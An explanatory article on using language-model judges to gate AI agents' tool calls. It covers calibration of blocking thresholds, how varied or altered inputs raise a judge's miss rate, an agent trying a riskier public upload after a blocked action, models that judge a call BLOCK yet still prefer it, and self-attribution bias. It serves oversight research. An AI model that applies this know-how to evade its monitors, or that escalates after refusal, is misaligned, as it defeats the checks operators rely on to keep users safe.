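A miss is less likely in ordinary work because most actions are safe. Ray shows that if each action is unsafe with probability q, independently of the others, qβ replaces β in the formula. If one action in a hundred is unsafe, the same judge has a 0.5% chance of a miss in 50 calls.

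Real errors are rarely independent. If a judge always gives the same answer to the same input, an agent gains nothing by repeating a refused request. But an attacker can vary the request until one version passes and then reuse that version, which makes the risk higher than the formula's estimate.

### The trade-off for a fixed judge

In Ray's experiments, the judge gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer unsafe actions through but blocks more safe ones. If the judge gives the same score to an email with a client's home address and one with the company's public address, no threshold can separate them. The gate either lets the first through or wrongly blocks the second.

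Ray uses a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to find the best possible trade-off. Let I be the information available before the decision, such as the judge's score. For each permitted miss rate β, define

roc(β) = the lowest false-block rate of any rule that uses only I and misses at most β of unsafe actions

The optimal rule compares how probable the information is for an unsafe action and for a safe one. It blocks when the ratio

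P(I | unsafe) / P(I | safe)

is above a cutoff, and may have to decide at random when the ratio equals the cutoff. If a higher score always means a higher ratio, a simple threshold on the score is optimal. No other way of processing the same information can achieve fewer false blocks at that miss rate.

Better results therefore require better information. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same call and the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from an untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that received only the call could do no better than chance. When the input also included the instruction's source, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised case as riskier in almost every pair. A 3-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than chance, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model always gave both cases the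 same score.

Anthropic also gave the judge in Claude Code more context, including whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved changes. After this and other changes, the judge's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

But extra information can also make a particular judge worse. Ray's theorem concerns the best possible rule, which can ignore unhelpful information, but such information may mislead a language model. When Anthropic included the agent's own messages and tool results, the judge did worse on cases where the agent had gone beyond the user's wishes. Anthropic now removes both, partly so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve an action. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest unsafe actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

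### Choosing a threshold from examples

An operator can set the threshold with *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that works even if the judge's scores are not accurate probabilities. The operator collects n examples of unsafe actions, has the judge score them and chooses a target miss rate τ. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1) × τ, rounded down

With 39 examples and a target of 5%, k is 2, so the gate blocks every action that scores at least as high as the second-lowest score among the examples. A new unsafe action can get through only if its score is among the two lowest of the 40 scores, counting its own. If the new action is equally likely to have any rank among the 40, the chance that it gets through is at most 2/40, or 5%.

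The argument requires the examples and the new unsafe actions to be *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. This holds, for example, if they are all independent draws from the same source.

Ray extends the method to runs of up to H calls by setting τ = δ/H, where δ is the accepted risk for a whole run. The chance of at least one miss in a run is at most the sum of the chances at each call, which is at most δ. This step doesn't require the errors to be independent. But the bound holds on average over the sets of examples the operator might have collected, and an unlucky set can produce a gate with a higher miss rate.

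#### Why the gate may end up blocking everything

If there are too few examples, k is zero and no score can serve as the threshold. The method then blocks every action, which meets the target but makes the agent useless.

For a single call and a 5% target, the operator needs at least 19 unsafe examples to avoid this. For a run of 50 calls with the same total risk, the target per call is 0.1%, and the operator needs at least 999. If the operator calibrates on whole runs instead of single calls, the target doesn't have to be divided by H, but the recorded runs must be exchangeable with the runs the gate will check.

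Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. He repeatedly split these instructions in half, set the blocking threshold on one half and tested it on the other. When the target was to miss at most 5% of attacks, all 23 judges blocked everything, because half of the 35 attacks were too few to set a less strict threshold. At a 10% target, the threshold was the lowest score of any attack in the half used to set it. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, then missed 1.0% of attacks but wrongly blocked 78% of ordinary tasks. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of attacks, but the statistical uncertainty was too large to confirm that it met the target.

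The judges behind these figures received only short instructions, without the tool calls or history that would help to interpret them, so the results don't show that judges always block most safe work. In a smaller test with 60 hand-picked tool calls, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4% of unsafe calls at the 10% target and wrongly blocked only 3% of safe ones. Hand-picked calls may be easier to judge than those in real use.

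#### When the input changes

In another of Ray's tests, altering the text the judge reads, without changing the underlying request, raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges. A certificate calibrated on unaltered examples no longer holds, because the altered actions are not exchangeable with those examples.

If someone can prove that alterations raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the bound on the risk of a run becomes

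δ + H × η

For 50 calls, an η of 1 percentage point adds 50 points to the bound. The operator could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, δ/H − η, but this works only if η is smaller than δ/H. With δ = 5% and 50 calls, η would have to be below 0.1 percentage points. Testing a few alterations can't establish such a limit, because an attacker may find a more damaging one. If an attacker can make unsafe actions receive any score that safe ones receive, a gate based on those scores can avoid all misses only by blocking every action.

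*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for different fields of a tool call. Thresholds calibrated on three groups of AgentDojo tasks also stayed within a 2% risk budget on a fourth group with different tools, in all 24 conditions tested. But when the attacker's exact wording no longer appeared in the calls, a threshold calibrated on the old attacks let through 4.8% of the new attacks on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the rate back within the budget, but an operator needs examples of those attacks to do this.

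### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

Calibration on recorded actions can also fail without an attacker. When a gate blocks a call, the agent tries something else, and its new proposal may never have appeared in runs without a gate. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude's next idea was to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A gate's refusal can have the same effect as that technical failure.

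Ray proves with a small example that runs without a gate can't settle how a system will behave with one. Two agents each make two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. The first proposal is unsafe with probability q. The agents differ only in what they do after a refusal:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Second proposal if the gate allows the first | Always safe | Always safe |
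| Second proposal if the gate blocks the first | Always safe | Unsafe with probability p |

Without a gate, nothing blocks the first proposal, so the two agents produce identical logs, and the judge's error rates are the same in both.

Now suppose the operator wants no misses at all. The judge can't tell a safe first proposal from an unsafe one, so the gate must block it for both agents. With agent A, the gate can then allow the second proposal. With agent B, it must block that one as well. The expected number of safe actions blocked is

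A: 1 − q
B: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

If q is 0.1 and p is 0.3, this is 0.9 for A and 1.6 for B. The operator can't tell from the logs and the judge's scores which value applies, because the data are the same in both cases. To find out, the operator has to observe how the agent responds to refusals.

A gate can also use the scores of proposals it has already blocked. In a second constructed example, an agent gets another try after a refusal, and the judge always gives the second proposal a low score. But the second proposal is unsafe 60% of the time if the first had a high score, and only 2% of the time if the first had a low one. With a 5% limit on risk, the best gate that also uses the first score wrongly blocks 0.55 safe proposals per run on average, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

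#### Live runs with a gate

Ray then ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent on AgentDojo 949 times per condition, with a judge screening its tool calls. The strict gate used a smaller Qwen model as its judge and a low threshold, while the lenient gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold.

| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (of 949 runs) | 45 | 30 | 4 |
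| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking 78% of all the agent's calls. (The 78% for Gemma-2-9B was a share of ordinary tasks, so the two figures measure different things.) In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's overall reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

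In another 389 pairs of runs, Ray compared the same task and attack with and without a gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can push an agent into a different attack. Some of these successes may be due to chance, since the results varied slightly when he repeated the runs without a gate.

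The agent was small and completed few tasks, so the exact rates are weak evidence about stronger models. The method applies more widely, however. To measure how much harm a gate prevents, a developer has to run the agent with the gate in place.

### Can an agent be its own gate?

An operator could ask the agent to judge its own actions instead of adding a separate judge. This works only if a judgement of "unsafe" stops the action.

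Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested this in three open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They used 60 scenarios in which a proposed tool call was technically possible but violated the stated policy. In one version of each scenario, the model had to label the call ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it had to choose the next call from several candidates.

| Model | Judged the call BLOCK but still preferred it (of 60) |
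|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 60 |

Chen and colleagues measured the models' preferences by the probabilities the models gave to candidate calls, and the models didn't execute any of the calls. The results therefore show a gap between judgement and preference, but don't measure how often deployed agents cause harm.

Chen and colleagues found evidence against one possible explanation, that the models lose information about the policy when they choose an action. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity while they judged cases could still partly distinguish safe from unsafe cases when the models were choosing an action.

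They then changed the internal activity directly. A change that pushed the judgement strongly towards BLOCK barely affected the choice of action. At the standard strength, its effect on that choice was 1.0% to 3.6% as large as that of a change designed to alter the choice. In these models, the processes that produce the judgement therefore seem only loosely connected to those that select the action.

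Text had a much larger effect. When the researchers wrote "Safety judgment: BLOCK" into the prompt before the final choice, all three models' preferences shifted noticeably away from the unsafe call. So telling an agent about a refusal can improve its next choice, but the agent can still make the unsafe call.

Separate software has to enforce a gate's verdict. If a program reads the model's answer and blocks the call whenever the answer is BLOCK, the model can't override its own verdict. An instruction to "check that each action is safe before you act" doesn't provide this protection, because the same model makes the check and then determines whether the action goes ahead.

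A gate can reliably enforce a model's verdict even when the verdict is wrong. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate the same action as safer when they believe they took it themselves. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated. A separate judge avoids part of this problem if it doesn't know who proposed the action and doesn't receive the agent's explanation.

### Why use a judge at all?

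Many harmful actions break no written rule. In an example from *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, an agent has to fix a database connection that keeps timing out. It attributes the timeouts to a firewall and opens the database to the whole internet. A check on permissions and syntax allows this, because the agent has permission to change firewall rules and the command is valid. A judge that is also given the original problem could recognise that the response is out of proportion.

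An operator could add a rule against opening databases to the internet, but other limits change with every task. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses. For each task, the user's message states which systems the agent may attack, while the fixed policy contains only the rules that all tasks share. A judge can compare each proposed call with the user's message.

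Judges still make mistakes in these cases. Anthropic found that when its judge allowed an unsafe action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Where consent matters, asking the user to confirm the exact action, as LeanGuard does, is safer than having a judge infer consent from the conversation.

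### Letting a judge tighten a formal gate

An operator can gain a judge's help without giving up the guarantees of a formal gate. The combined gate allows an action only if both agree:

allow ⇔ (the formal gate allows) ∧ (the judge approves)

Like other gates that can only allow or block, the judge never makes the system more permissive. If the formal gate is sound for its policy, the combined gate is too, even if an attacker completely controls the judge. The judge can, however, add false blocks.

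*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this for checks on whether an agent has really finished its work. Its software accepts no other way of combining a judge with a fixed check. If approval from either one were enough, the judge could instead add misses but no false blocks, because it could approve something that the fixed check rejects.

*Sapien* applies the same principle to tool calls. A user asks an agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. The formal policy permits the agent to read only that file and send one email to Alice's address. A judge then decides only whether the email is a faithful summary of the file. It receives just those two texts, which leaves less room for planted instructions. If something in the file still fools the judge, Alice may get a bad summary, but the agent can't send the file to anyone else.

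In LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built, the judge's approval could be one more requirement for allowing a call. It should not be enough on its own, because a mistaken approval could then allow a call that the gate would otherwise refuse. A judge can also make a gate less strict indirectly by giving it false facts, as the language model in MENTOR can.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends a similar division for agents that improve themselves. The judge reviews only what fixed checks can't assess, such as whether a change teaches the agent something general or merely copies a training case. It can't approve a change that the fixed checks have rejected.

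Claude Code instead uses some fixed rules to let a call run without consulting the judge, for example when the agent only reads files or edits code inside the project. This saves time, but the judge never checks an unsafe call that such a rule permits. Anthropic therefore suspends user rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command.

#### What the combination doesn't solve

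The guarantee covers only the formal policy. If that policy doesn't mention personal data, a judge that looks for it adds protection, but the combined gate can still miss an email that contains some. The formal checks may also be weaker than they appear. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired theirs, the checks rejected all 209 pieces of deliberately damaged work in a test set, but accepted 23.3% of the work damaged in new ways.

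A judge's veto can also cause harm when stopping is unsafe, for example when a key is about to expire. The judge must therefore not be able to veto the fallback, and at least one action that keeps the system in its safe region must always remain available.

Judges also add delay and cost. *NOMOS* (2026) tested its own version of a gate in which a language model checks every call that would change data. Simulated airline conversations took 74% longer on average with this gate, whereas a fixed check took microseconds. If the formal gate runs first, the judge doesn't have to check calls that the formal gate would refuse anyway.

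Several judges can catch more unsafe actions than one judge can, but only if they make different mistakes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* sends each proposed change to a panel of models from different families, assigned roles such as security auditor and database administrator. On test scenarios with a clear answer, a single judge approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The median delay was 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the level of risk.

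Suppose a gate uses three judges that each miss 18.5% of unsafe actions, and blocks an action if any of them objects. The gate misses only 0.6% of unsafe actions if the judges' errors are independent, but still misses 18.5% if they always err on the same actions. Models trained on similar data may miss the same actions, so an operator has to measure how often the judges fail together. Adding judges can also block more safe actions. Three judges that each wrongly object to 5% of safe actions could together block as many as 15%.
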